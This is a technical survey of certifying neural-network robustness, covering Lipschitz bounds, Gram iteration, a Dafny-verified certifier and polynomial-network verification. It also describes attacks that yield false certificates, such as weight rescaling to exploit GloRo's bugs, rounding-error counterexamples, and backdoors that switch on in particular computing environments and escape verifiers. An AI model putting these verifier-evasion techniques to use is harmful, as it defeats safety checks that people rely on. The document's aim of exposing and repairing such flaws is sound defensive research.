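*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that updates the matrix instead of a vector. It repeatedly replaces M with its Gram matrix, MᵀM. After n steps, it takes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), then takes the square root n more times.

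To see why the result is never too low, let σ₁, σ₂, … be the singular values of M, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. The largest, σ₁, is the spectral norm. Each Gram step squares all of them, and the square of the Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares. With N = 2ⁿ⁺¹, the result after n steps is therefore

(σ₁ᴺ + σ₂ᴺ + …)^(1/N),

which is at least σ₁ because the other terms can't be negative. If there are k singular values, it is also at most k^(1/N) times σ₁.

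For example, let M be the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose spectral norm is 2, and start power iteration at v = (0.1, 1). Let the margin at an input x be 3 minus the first output of M, or 3 − 2x₁. The answer changes at x₁ = 1.5, so the true radius around x₀ = (0, 0) is 1.5.

| Steps | Power iteration | Radius it certifies | Gram iteration | Radius it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.015 | 2.96 | 2.236 | 1.342 |
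| 1 | 1.189 | 2.52 | 2.031 | 1.477 |
| 2 | 1.777 | 1.69 | 2.001 | 1.499 |
| 3 | 1.982 | 1.51 | 2.000002 | 1.499999 |

A program that stops power iteration at 1.189 certifies a radius of 2.52, but the input (2, 0) is a counterexample. All four radii from power iteration are invalid, while all four from Gram iteration are valid, including the one computed before the first step.

Running power iteration until it converges does not fully solve the problem, because the estimate can nearly stop changing while it is still too low. From v = (0.001, 1), the first two estimates are 1.000002 and 1.000024. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.001 would accept 1.000024 and certify a radius of almost 3, twice the true one. If the starting vector has no component in the first direction, the estimate stays at 1 forever.

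Delattre and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision within 15 steps for all of them. Power iteration typically needed more than 2,000 steps, and sometimes as many as 5,000, and it underestimated the norm at every step. A Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies two matrices, but Gram iteration was still faster at equal precision. They also tested an earlier method that is meant to give an upper bound on the norm but computes it with power iteration. For one layer of a trained image classifier, it returned 2.03, below the reference value of 2.05. The reference value also came from power iteration, so the true norm may be higher still.

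Delattre and colleagues assume that convolutional layers use circular padding, where the image wraps around at its edges. This lets them split one large matrix into many small ones. Most networks pad with zeros instead. A zero-padded convolution is part of a circular one on a slightly larger image, so a verifier can get a valid bound by running the method at the larger size.

### False certificates from GloRo's code

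Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that GloRo's published code could issue false certificates for reasons unrelated to how power iteration converges.

One fault was in the rescaling. The program should have divided each new vector by its length, but it divided by the length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid dividing by zero. This makes almost no difference for a vector of ordinary length, but for a layer whose only weight is 10⁻⁵, MᵀMv has length 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ then gives a vector of length 0.09 instead of 1, and further steps shorten it again. The code computed that layer's norm as about 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, which is almost 6 per cent too low.

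Tobler and colleagues exploited this fault on a digit classifier. They trained the network on MNIST without trying to make it robust, and it reached 98.45 per cent accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. Since ReLU(x/2) is half of ReLU(x), the two changes cancel, and the network's true sensitivity stays essentially the same. But the computed norm of the second-to-last layer fell much faster than its weights did.

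At radius 1.58, GloRo's certifier reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42 per cent, meaning the share of the 10,000 test images that the network classified correctly and the program certified. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. The true figure therefore can't be higher than 13.18 per cent. (Brau and colleagues write that the share of adversarial examples was greater than the certified share, but 86.82 per cent is less than 98.42.)

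This is an error in the code, and correct rescaling removes it. A one-weight layer has only one direction, so power iteration without the error would give the exact norm immediately. The false radius of 2.52 in the table above comes from an implementation with no mistakes, so fixing GloRo's rescaling would not correct it. Nor would the division error in GloRo be fixed by replacing power iteration with a method that overestimates the norm.

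Another bug affected the final comparison. When the code computes the extra output, it should exclude only the predicted class, but it excluded every class whose output equalled the predicted one. If all outputs were equal, no other class remained to compare, and the program certified the answer at any radius, even though an exact tie lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient descent to look for an input whose outputs are all zero, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for networks trained on three image sets. They reported both bugs to GloRo's developers. They also showed that, for extremely small weights, floating-point arithmetic alone can make the computed Lipschitz constant zero.

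### A certifier proved correct in Dafny

Tobler and colleagues then wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks mathematical proofs about the code. For each pair of classes, the program computes a Lipschitz constant for the margin between them by multiplying the norms of all layers except the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last layer. For each output, it checks that the margin of the top class over every other class is larger than ε times the constant for that pair. Dafny's verifier checked the proof that whenever the program returns "certified", the network classifies every input within ε of the original the same way.

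Every approximation in the program is an overestimate. The program uses Gram iteration for the norms. After each step, it cuts the numbers to 16 decimal places to keep them manageable, then adds a bound on the norm of what it cut off. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with (r + x/r)/2. The result is never below √x for any positive r. For √2, starting at 2, the guesses are 1.5, 1.41667 and 1.414216, and the true value is about 1.414214. The arithmetic uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. The proof assumes a few standard theorems, such as the fact that the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm.

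To measure what the proof costs, Tobler and colleagues trained three networks with GloRo and compared their program with GloRo's own certifier:

| Image set | Radius | Certified by the Dafny program | Certified by GloRo's code | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.76% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 83.70% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 46.42% | 19 hours |

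On MNIST the difference is two images out of 10,000, and both may well be robust. Attacks left 97.46 per cent of the answers unchanged, so at most 1.72 percentage points of robust images went uncertified. Once the constants have been computed, each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds.

The formula for Gram iteration shows why the computed norms are only slightly too high. The MNIST network has eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, so each matrix has at most 128 singular values. After the program's 11 steps, each computed norm is at most 128^(1/4096) times its true value, or 0.12 per cent too high. The product over eight layers is therefore less than 1 per cent too high, not counting the small allowances for shortened numbers.

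The restriction to simple networks is a much greater drawback. The Dafny program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and its CIFAR-10 network had a verified robust accuracy of 35.95 per cent. Tobler and colleagues cite 78.1 per cent at the same radius for the most advanced networks, whose certifiers have no machine-checked proof. The theorem also assumes that the network computes with real numbers, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that the slack in such certificates does not compensate for rounding errors in a deployed network.

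### Estimates for training and bounds for certification

During training, slightly underestimating L does little harm. It makes the penalty on a steep network a little too weak, so the trained network may be somewhat harder to certify. No robustness claim depends on the estimate, as long as someone computes a proved bound after the weights are final. Tobler and colleagues therefore consider GloRo's code sufficient for training, but they want a verified certifier to check the outputs in safety-critical use.

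Leino and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between training and the final bound. During training, they save time by reusing the vector from the previous step and running only a few iterations. They acknowledge that the result may not be an upper bound. They want a true upper bound after training, and write that the power method "must be run to convergence" to get it. However, the power method's estimate approaches the true value from below, even when it is run to convergence.

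Training may even make it harder for power iteration to converge. *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) suggests that underestimates are likely in trained Lipschitz networks because they are optimised against power iteration. Such training shrinks the singular values in the directions that the iteration has found, which can leave several singular values close together. The post adds that an estimate within a small margin of the true norm still gives a meaningful guarantee.

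Adding a margin to the estimate is sound if someone can prove that the margin is large enough. Let c be the component of the starting vector, scaled to length 1, along the direction that M stretches most. After t steps, the true norm is at most the estimate divided by |c|^(1/(2t)). The value of c is unknown, but for a random start in 1,000 dimensions, |c| is below 4 × 10⁻⁸ with a probability of only about one in a million. After 1,000 steps, raising the estimate by 0.9 per cent therefore gives a bound that fails in about one run in a million. The program has to draw the vector after training ends, because a vector kept from training is not independent of the weights. Gram iteration reaches similar precision in about a dozen steps, with no chance of failure in exact arithmetic.

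### Layers whose norm is known in advance

According to Brau and colleagues, most current designs avoid the estimate by building every layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The network's constant is then also 1, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. They describe three ways to build such layers. The first adds a training penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, whose singular values are all 1. The matrices only get close to orthogonal, so the constant still needs a proof. The second uses a formula to convert freely chosen numbers into weights with a norm of at most 1. The third restricts the optimiser to orthogonal matrices.

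Some of the formulas are exact. AOL divides each column of a matrix by a number computed directly from the Gram matrix. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), it divides the columns by √2 and √3, which reduces the spectral norm from 1.618 to exactly 1.

Others are iterations that a program has to cut short, and whether this is safe depends on the formula. Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weight matrix by an estimate of its norm from power iteration. With the estimate of 1.189 for the matrix with entries 2 and 1, the normalised layer still has a norm of 1.68. The Björck–Bowie iteration, which some designs use to make a matrix orthogonal, is much safer to cut short. Each step replaces a singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2, whose absolute value is at most 1 when s is between 0 and 2. A single step on the badly normalised layer turns its singular values of 1.68 and 0.84 into 0.14 and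 0.96, which brings its norm below 1.

SOC, a method for convolutions, uses the exponential of a matrix A for which Aᵀ = −A. This exponential is exactly orthogonal, but it is an infinite series, and the program adds up only the first few terms. For the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), stopping after the squared term gives a norm of 1.118. Certified radii calculated with a Lipschitz constant of 1 for this layer would be too large, unless the calculation also allowed for the missing terms.

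Brau and colleagues consider power iteration's low estimates a design problem in several of these methods, and they recommend bounding from above. They decline to rank the methods by performance, because the best choice depends on the network, the available memory and the required radius. LipNeXt, a recent design with over a billion parameters, uses reduced numerical precision so that maintaining the constraint takes less computation. Its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training. Transformers remain hard to certify. Standard attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

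## Distance to the decision boundary in polynomial networks

The exact robust radius of an input is its distance to the nearest point on the decision boundary. A certificate based on a Lipschitz constant usually gives a smaller radius. If every activation function is a polynomial, the margin over a rival class is a polynomial in the inputs, and the boundary with that class is where this polynomial is zero. The nearest boundary point then satisfies a system of polynomial equations, which normally has finitely many solutions. A verifier that has all the solutions has every candidate for the nearest point, even when the system has many variables.

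### Four candidates on an ellipse

One example is a network with inputs x and y, two hidden neurons that compute (x/2)² and y², and the margin 1 − x²/4 − y². The decision boundary is the ellipse x²/4 + y² = 1. At the test point (0.5, 0) the margin is 0.9375.

The line from the test point to the nearest boundary point must meet the boundary at a right angle, since otherwise a small move along the boundary would shorten it. The gradient of x²/4 + y², which is (x/2, 2y), is also at right angles to the boundary. For some number λ, the nearest point therefore satisfies

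x − 0.5 + λx/2 = 0, y + 2λy = 0 and x²/4 + y² = 1.

The middle equation requires y = 0 or λ = −0.5. If y = 0, then x = ±2. If λ = −0.5, then x = 2/3 and y = ±√(8/9).

| Solution | λ | Distance from (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 0.943) and (2/3, −0.943) | −0.5 | 0.957 |
| (2, 0) | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| (−2, 0) | −2.5 | 2.5 |

Newton's method, started at the test point with λ = 0, stays on the x-axis. x takes the values 4.25, 2.596, 2.068 and 2.001 as the method converges to (2, 0). A verifier that relied on this solution alone would certify a radius of 1.5. The certificate would be false, because the input (0.5, 1) is at distance 1 from the test point and has a margin of −0.0625.

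### The equations for a whole network

Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, set up the same equations for any number of inputs and classes. For a test point ξ that the network assigns to class c, and a rival class c′, they solve

x − ξ + λ∇(f_c′ − f_c)(x) = 0 and f_c′(x) = f_c(x),

where f_c is the network's output for class c. With n inputs, this is n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns.

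A point where c and c′ tie is on the decision boundary only if no third class has a higher output there. Adding that condition for every other class would give n + k − 1 equations for k classes, or 17 instead of 9 for a network with 8 inputs and 10 classes. Alexandr and colleagues prove that the verifier can leave the condition out. Suppose x* is the nearest tie between c and any rival, but a third class has a higher output than c at x*. Class c has the highest output at ξ, so it must tie with the third class somewhere on the straight line from ξ to x*. This tie is closer to ξ than x* is, which contradicts the choice of x*.

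### How many solutions there are

The Euclidean distance degree of a boundary is the number of complex solutions for a generic test point, meaning one outside an exceptional set of measure zero. The degree is 4 for the ellipse, 3 for a parabola and 2 for a circle. All four of the ellipse's solutions are real for the test point (0.5, 0), but for (1.8, 0) two of them have x = 2.4 and y² = −0.44, so they are not real.

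For a network with one hidden layer of h neurons, activation function xᵈ and generic weights, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the degree is

d(1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)^(m−1)), where m is the smaller of n and h.

With d = 2 this is only 2m, or at most 1,568 for an image of 784 pixels. With d = 3 it is 3(2ᵐ − 1), which is 765 for m = 8, about 3 million for m = 20 and about 3 × 10²³⁶ for m = 784. For deeper networks with s hidden layers of at least n neurons each, the same formula holds with m = n and d replaced by dˢ. Narrow layers reduce the count. A network with two inputs and hidden layers of 2, 1 and 1 squaring neurons has degree 16, compared with 64 for a generic curve of the same polynomial degree.

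Only real solutions can be nearest points, and they usually make up a small share of the total. For one input and an infinitely wide random network, the expected number of real solutions is d/√(2d − 1), or about 5 out of 50 when d = 50. Homotopy continuation, the numerical method that Alexandr and colleagues use, still has to follow the non-real solutions.

When the boundary is quadratic, the paper's proof reduces the system to one polynomial equation in λ, so a verifier could use one-variable root isolation to show that it has found every solution. But the reduction assumes a generic test point. For the ellipse and (0.5, 0), it gives only λ = −1.5 and λ = −2.5. It misses λ = −0.5, which gives the nearest points, because it divides by zero there. A sound verifier has to check values of λ that cause division by zero separately.

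### Homotopy continuation

Homotopy continuation gradually changes a system with known solutions into the target system and follows each solution as it moves. For the ellipse, the starting system can be the same equations with the test point at the centre, (0, 0). Its solutions are (±2, 0) and (0, ±1). As the test point moves to (0.5, 0), the first pair stays fixed while the second pair moves to (2/3, ±0.943).

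The program follows each path in steps, predicting the next point along the path's tangent and then correcting the prediction with Newton's method. From (0, 1), one long step gives the prediction (0.667, 1), and two corrections bring y to 0.944 and then 0.9428.

Paths can also collide. If the test point continued along the x-axis to (1.5, 0), three of the four solutions would meet at (2, 0). To avoid collisions on the way, Alexandr and colleagues join an easy system G to the target F by

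H(z, t) = γ(1 − t)G(z) + tF(z),

where t runs from 0 to 1 and γ is a random complex number. For almost every γ, the paths stay apart until t = 1. The easy system often has more solutions than the target. Three quadratic equations can have up to eight solutions, so a standard start for the ellipse has eight paths, four of which go to infinity.

The certification algorithm does the following:

1. Find the network's answer at ξ.
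2. For each rival class, track every path and keep the real endpoints.
3. Take the smallest distance from ξ to any of these endpoints.
4. Certify the answer if this distance is greater than ε.

### Experiments on small networks and attention

Alexandr and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks with 8 inputs, 2 classes, and hidden layers of 6 or 10 neurons. They trained the networks to misclassify chosen points just inside the stated distance, so that 80 of the 160 test cases had a known counterexample. The algorithm certified none of those 80. This is good evidence against frequent errors, but it is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3.7 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Each case took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds with quadratic activations and 4.5 to 5.8 seconds with cubic ones.

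They also counted solutions for lightning self-attention, a version of transformer attention without the softmax function. Its outputs are cubic polynomials in the inputs.

| Input numbers | Generic cubic boundary | Attention, smallest count | Attention, largest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 7 | 39 |
| 6 | 189 | 7 | 143 |
| 8 | 765 | 7 | 479 |
| 10 | 3,069 | 7 | 1,155 |

The number of solutions depends strongly on how the input is divided into tokens, the pieces that attention compares with one another. Splitting ten numbers into two tokens of five gave as many as 1,155 solutions, while splitting them into five tokens of two gave at most 117.

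Strictly speaking, these counts are lower bounds, although Alexandr and colleagues describe them as exact. They found the counts by monodromy, which starts from one solution, moves the weights and the test point around closed loops, and collects the other solutions it reaches. The method stops when the count stabilises, a heuristic that can miss solutions.

### Whether the radius is exact

With generic weights and perfect path tracking, the computed radius is exact. But in floating-point arithmetic, the program can lose a solution without reporting an error. When two paths run close together and the prediction step is too long, Newton's method can converge to the wrong path. *A Robust Numerical Path Tracking Algorithm for Polynomial Homotopy Continuation* (2019) demonstrated this path jumping in three leading packages, including an earlier version of HomotopyContinuation.jl, the package Alexandr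 and colleagues use. According to *Mixed Precision Path Tracking for Polynomial Homotopy Continuation* (2019), the usual way to guard against path jumping is to allow only two or three Newton corrections per step and to set a tolerance smaller than the smallest distance between any two paths. That distance is normally unknown in advance.

If both paths to the nearest points of the ellipse jumped to the paths ending at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the verifier would report a radius of 1.5. The duplicate endpoints would reveal the error. If a path jumps onto one going to infinity, the list of solutions is one short and contains no duplicate. *Robust certified numerical homotopy tracking* (Beltrán and Leykin, 2011) describes a third possibility, in which two paths swap and the set of endpoints is still correct. This is harmless here because the verifier needs only that set.

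Alexandr and colleagues rely on the random γ, adaptive step sizes and endgames, which are special methods for the last part of a difficult path. They then keep every endpoint whose imaginary part is below a tolerance. A generous tolerance is safer, because wrongly rejecting a real solution can make the radius too large, while wrongly accepting a non-real one can only make it smaller. They do not mention interval certification of the solutions when describing their implementation.

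The software already has a function for that. Breiding, Rose and Timme (2020), in *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic*, use Krawczyk's method, an interval version of Newton's method. For one equation F(y) = 0, an interval I, a point y₀ in it and a number Y close to 1/F′(y₀), the program computes

K = y₀ − Y·F(y₀) + (1 − Y·F′(I))(I − y₀).

If K lies inside I, then I contains a solution. If the factor 1 − Y·F′(I) is also small enough, that solution is the only one in I. For y² − 8/9 = 0 with I = [0.94, 0.95] and y₀ = 0.943, K is about [0.94276, 0.94283], so there is a solution in that range. A related test proves that a solution is real. Breiding and colleagues certified 3,264 solutions of a geometry problem in under three seconds, while an older program took more than 36 hours.

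Certifying every solution on the list doesn't prove that the list is complete. Breiding and colleagues certified 92,752 solutions of a problem from mechanical engineering for which earlier researchers had reported 92,736. Certifying each solution on the earlier list would not have revealed the 16 that were missing.

If the number of distinct certified solutions reaches a proved upper bound, no solution is missing. This happens for the ellipse, where the bound is four and four solutions are certified. The formulas for generic weights also give an upper bound for other networks, because special weights can only lower the degree. But if they do lower it, the certified count stays below the bound even when every solution has been found. There is no such formula for the attention layers.

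One can also certify the paths. *Belyi map verification using certified path tracking* (2026) describes how the program Algpath encloses a solution in a small box, computes a step over which the box provably still encloses it, and then tightens the box, which rules out jumping to another path. Paths that go to infinity are still a problem, so it helps to start from a system with exactly as many solutions as the target.

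### Singular solutions and singular boundaries

For the test point (1.5, 0), three solutions coincide at (2, 0). Newton's method converges slowly there, and Krawczyk's method can't certify the solution because it works only for solutions that don't coincide with others. Such test points are exceptional, but for test points near them, the paths come close together and jumps become more likely.

A boundary with a sharp point causes a worse error, even in exact arithmetic. Let the margin be y² − x³, which a network with three cubic hidden neurons can compute, and let the test point be (−1, 0). The nearest boundary point is a cusp at (0, 0), at distance 1. The gradient of the margin is zero there, so the cusp does not satisfy the first equation, which would require it to equal the test point. The system has four solutions, none of them real. The published algorithm starts with a radius of infinity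 and lowers it only when it finds a real endpoint, so it would certify this input at every distance. That certificate is false, because the input (1, 0), at distance 2, has a margin of −1.

Generic weights don't produce cusps, but to cover all weights, a verifier must also look for boundary points where the margin's gradient is zero and add them to the candidates, as it does with kinks in one dimension. Comparing the number of critical points found with the generic degree, which is 9 for this network, would also expose the problem.

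### Branch and bound on larger polynomial networks

Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, avoid listing solutions. Their networks have no activation functions and become polynomial by multiplying layers together entry by entry. Their verifier, VPN, decides whether the margin g stays positive when each input number can vary between lᵢ and uᵢ. On each box it replaces g with

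g(z) + α Σ(zᵢ − lᵢ)(zᵢ − uᵢ).

The added terms are never positive inside the box, so the new function is never above g there. If α is large enough, the new function is also convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. If the bound is too loose, VPN splits the box.

For the margin 1 − q(x) from the earlier quartic example, α = 2 is enough to make the new function convex. On [−1.5, 1.5] this function is x⁴ − 0.5x − 3.5, and its minimum of −3.69 is a lower bound on the margin. Splitting the interval at zero raises the bound to −1.51, compared with the true minimum of −0.515.

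Two steps in VPN can still err in the unsafe direction. It computes α by power iteration, which can underestimate it, and it takes the final value from gradient descent as the minimum, which is too high if the descent stops early. Both are simple to fix. For the first, Abad Rocamora and colleagues give an alternative formula for α that uses interval bounds instead of power iteration. For the second, a convex function is never below its tangent, so the tangent's minimum over the box is a valid lower bound wherever the descent stops. If it stops at x = 0.4 in the example, the function's value of −3.674 is too high, but the tangent gives a valid bound of −3.943.

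These errors probably had little effect on the published results. On quadratic networks, VPN never certified more images than the solver Gurobi. It was also faster, taking about 1 second per image on small colour photographs, compared with 88 to 328 seconds for Gurobi.

VPN handles far larger inputs than the homotopy method. For a degree-4 network classifying photographs of 27,648 numbers each, it certified 21.7 per cent of images, against an upper bound of 21.9 per cent, but took an average of 2,481 seconds per image. It performs poorly at high degrees because its interval bounds on the second derivatives become too loose. For one degree-8 digit classifier, it certified 0.6 per cent of images, against an upper bound of 91.6 per cent.

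## Rounding error after the extremum has been found exactly

A complete candidate set contains the exact maximum, but a program introduces rounding error when it computes the function's value there. Double precision keeps about 16 significant digits, and single precision, which many deployed networks use, keeps about 7. Even a correct formula can therefore give an offset slightly too low or a radius slightly too large.

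Rounding can make a certificate false either when the verifier computes it or later, when the deployed network runs. Arithmetic that keeps only three significant digits illustrates both cases.

Suppose a network has one input x and the margin 2 − 3x. Starting from x₀ = 0, the answer changes at x = 2/3, so the exact radius is 2/3. The verifier rounds this up to 0.667. But the margin at x = 0.667 is −0.001, so the certificate is false.

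Suppose a deployed network has two outputs, ReLU(x + 1000) − 1000 and the constant 2, and picks the class with the larger one. In exact arithmetic, the first output equals x for x ≥ −1000. It is therefore at least 4 for every x within distance 2 of x₀ = 6, so a verifier that makes no rounding errors certifies the first class. But if the deployed network computes with three significant digits, it rounds 1004 to 1000. At x = 4 its first output is then 0, and it picks the other class. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not reveal this, because the rounding happens in the deployed network.

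### Outward rounding

Interval arithmetic can protect the verifier's own computation from rounding error by replacing each number with an interval that contains the exact value. As Kearfott (2018) explains, modern processors can round a result down or up on request. If the program rounds every lower end down and every upper end up, the result of each operation contains the exact range. Rump (2010) reviews what such methods can prove and where they fail.

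To compute an offset, the verifier encloses the critical point, evaluates the function on that enclosure and keeps the outer end. The upper offset for tanh on [−2, 2] with slope 0.5 works like this with four decimals:

| Quantity | Rounded to nearest | Rounded outward |
|---|---|---|
| √0.5 | 0.7071 | [0.7071, 0.7072] |
| x = artanh(√0.5) | 0.8814 | [0.8813, 0.8816] |
| tanh(x) | 0.7071 | [0.7070, 0.7073] |
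| 0.5x | 0.4407 | [0.4406, 0.4408] |
| tanh(x) − 0.5x | 0.2664 | [0.2662, 0.2667] |

The exact offset is about 0.26642. Ordinary rounding gives 0.2664, which is too low by 0.00002. The upper end of the last interval, 0.2667, is valid. The verifier treats every other candidate the same way and keeps the largest upper end. It also needs a proved error bound for its tanh and artanh routines, since these round too.

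Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked linear classifiers whose certificates lacked this protection. The exact radius for such a classifier is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, so no search is necessary. Their program moves an input towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries neighbouring floating-point numbers. On random classifiers with up to 100 inputs, it found a point within the radius that changed the classifier's answer about half the time. Some of these successes came from rounding in the measured distance. Using a proved upper bound on the distance instead reduced the rate to about 5 per cent. On classifiers trained to tell two digits apart, the highest rate fell from 23.24 to 0.16 per cent.

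They also attacked neural networks, but only with the ordinary distance calculation. β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound version of CROWN, wrongly verified 53 of 2,078 attacked images. A verifier that used the solver Gurobi wrongly verified 1,531 of 9,671 attacked images on a normally trained network, though the solver's tolerance probably caused some of these errors.

The rounding error depends on the number and size of the terms, so subtracting a small fixed amount from each radius would not make the certificates sound. In one constructed example, the error reached about 1,000 on a radius of over 10¹⁶, which is tiny in relative terms but more than a fixed allowance of 0.1 would cover. Outward rounding reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero.

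### Counterexamples at the edge of a certificate

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard gave the early demonstration for neural networks in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained robust networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used the complete verifier MIPVerify. Their attack has three steps:

1. Dim an image until the verifier only just certifies it.
2. Use the verifier to find an allowed input whose margin is almost the smallest possible.
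3. Add random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to that input's pixels until the running network changes its answer.

They tried 32 images from each of the two sets on five implementations of convolution and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, had counterexamples in 32 of its 64 cases, while the other implementations each had them in 8 to 18. The same weights can therefore have a counterexample on one system and not on another.

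These dimmed images are at the limit of what the verifier accepts, so the success rate does not apply to ordinary images. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard could obtain a false certificate from CROWN only with a network built for the purpose.

One proposed fix is to restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are coarse enough, rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes the numerical error entirely, so the verifier and the network compute the same values.

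### The order of addition

The order of addition, which Zombori and colleagues used to cause errors in MIPVerify's solvers, can also change a deployed network's output. In single precision, 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ gives 2 when evaluated from left to right. Adding the 1s to 2²⁴ one at a time and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0, because each 1 is lost to rounding. Interval arithmetic in the left-to-right order gives [2, 2], because no step needs rounding. That interval contains the exact sum but not the 0 that a deployed network might compute.

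In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity prove that interval arithmetic contains the deployed result if it uses the same order of additions at the same precision. If the environment may use any order, however, some sums have an order for which interval arithmetic misses a possible result. Sorting the terms by size does not solve the problem, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. When the order is known, a verifier can follow it. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) defines interval analysis directly on a network's floating-point operations, which makes the analysis sound for that execution.

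Szász and colleagues then built backdoors into a digit classifier that switch on in particular computing environments. One type detects precision by computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. Three others detect the order of addition, and of these, Order3 responds to far fewer orders than Order1. When a backdoor is active, accuracy falls from 98.11 to 0.11 per cent.

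They ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), a CPU or GPU, and batches of 1 or 10 images. They also ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on 100 test images:

| Backdoor | Environments that activated it | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
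| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Changing the batch size from 1 to 10 disabled the backdoor in Order1 when it ran in PyTorch on a GPU. MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN failed to detect the backdoor in Order2. DeepPoly, DeepZ and their two refined versions detected it, but the authors attribute this to luck because no theorem guarantees detection.

The precision result arises partly because a double-precision verifier was checking a network that would run in single precision. None of the environments tested activated Order3, so its false certificates are still hypothetical. Order2 is stronger evidence of a practical problem, since a real GPU setup activated it.

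Szász and colleagues don't propose a verifier that solves the problem. However, a verifier can use an error bound that holds for every order of summation, so that it doesn't have to find the worst one. A standard bound for a sum of n products is roughly n × u × (the sum of the products' absolute values), where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the four terms above, the bound is about 8, so the deployed result lies between −6 and 10, which is a wide range but does contain 0.

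### False certificates from exact arithmetic

Murray uses this kind of bound to make Lipschitz certificates hold for the deployed network. The work builds on Tobler and colleagues' Dafny certifier, which computes with exact fractions, so rounding occurs only in the network itself.

The certifier's slack does not cover this rounding. To find a certified point and a nearby point with a different answer, Murray's search starts from a test image, crosses the decision boundary with an attack and then bisects back towards the image. It found 30 counterexamples for each of the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had tested. The radii were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in single precision, at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision, and up to 9 × 10⁻³ in half precision, which keeps about three digits.

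A separate search around ordinary test images found no counterexample at the networks' standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. The search considered only images whose pixels take the usual 256 levels.

For MNIST, Murray then manipulated the weights to add 10⁶ to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost entirely cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In single precision, the large numbers lose their last digits before the subtraction, as in the three-digit example. Rounding errors at the output grow by a factor of about a million, but accuracy falls only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent.

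The exact certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images at radius 0.3. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. After similar changes to the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the search refuted 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of those issued. These are minimum counts, because the search can miss counterexamples.

### A bound on the deployed network's deviation

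Because of rounding, the deployed network's outputs for two inputs can differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. The deployed network therefore has no Lipschitz constant, and using a larger constant would not repair these certificates. Murray keeps the exact network's constant L and separately bounds the difference between the exact and deployed outputs.

Let E₀ bound the error that rounding causes in the margin at x₀, and let E bound this error anywhere in the ball. For an input x in the ball, the deployed margin is at least the exact margin minus E. The exact margin at x is at least the exact margin at x₀ minus Lε, and that is at least the deployed margin at x₀ minus E₀. The certifier therefore requires

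deployed margin at x₀ − Lε − E₀ − E > 0.

It computes the error bounds layer by layer. If D is the largest possible deviation entering a layer, the deviation leaving it is at most αD + β. The factor α is close to the spectral norm of the weight matrix W. The term β covers new rounding errors, and without biases it is roughly

(n + 1) × u × ‖|W|‖ × r,

where n is the number of inputs to the layer, |W| is W with every entry made positive, and r is the greatest possible length of the vector entering the layer. For n = 128, ‖|W|‖ = 4 and r = 10, this is about 0.0003 in single precision. The certifier also checks that no number can grow too large for the format.

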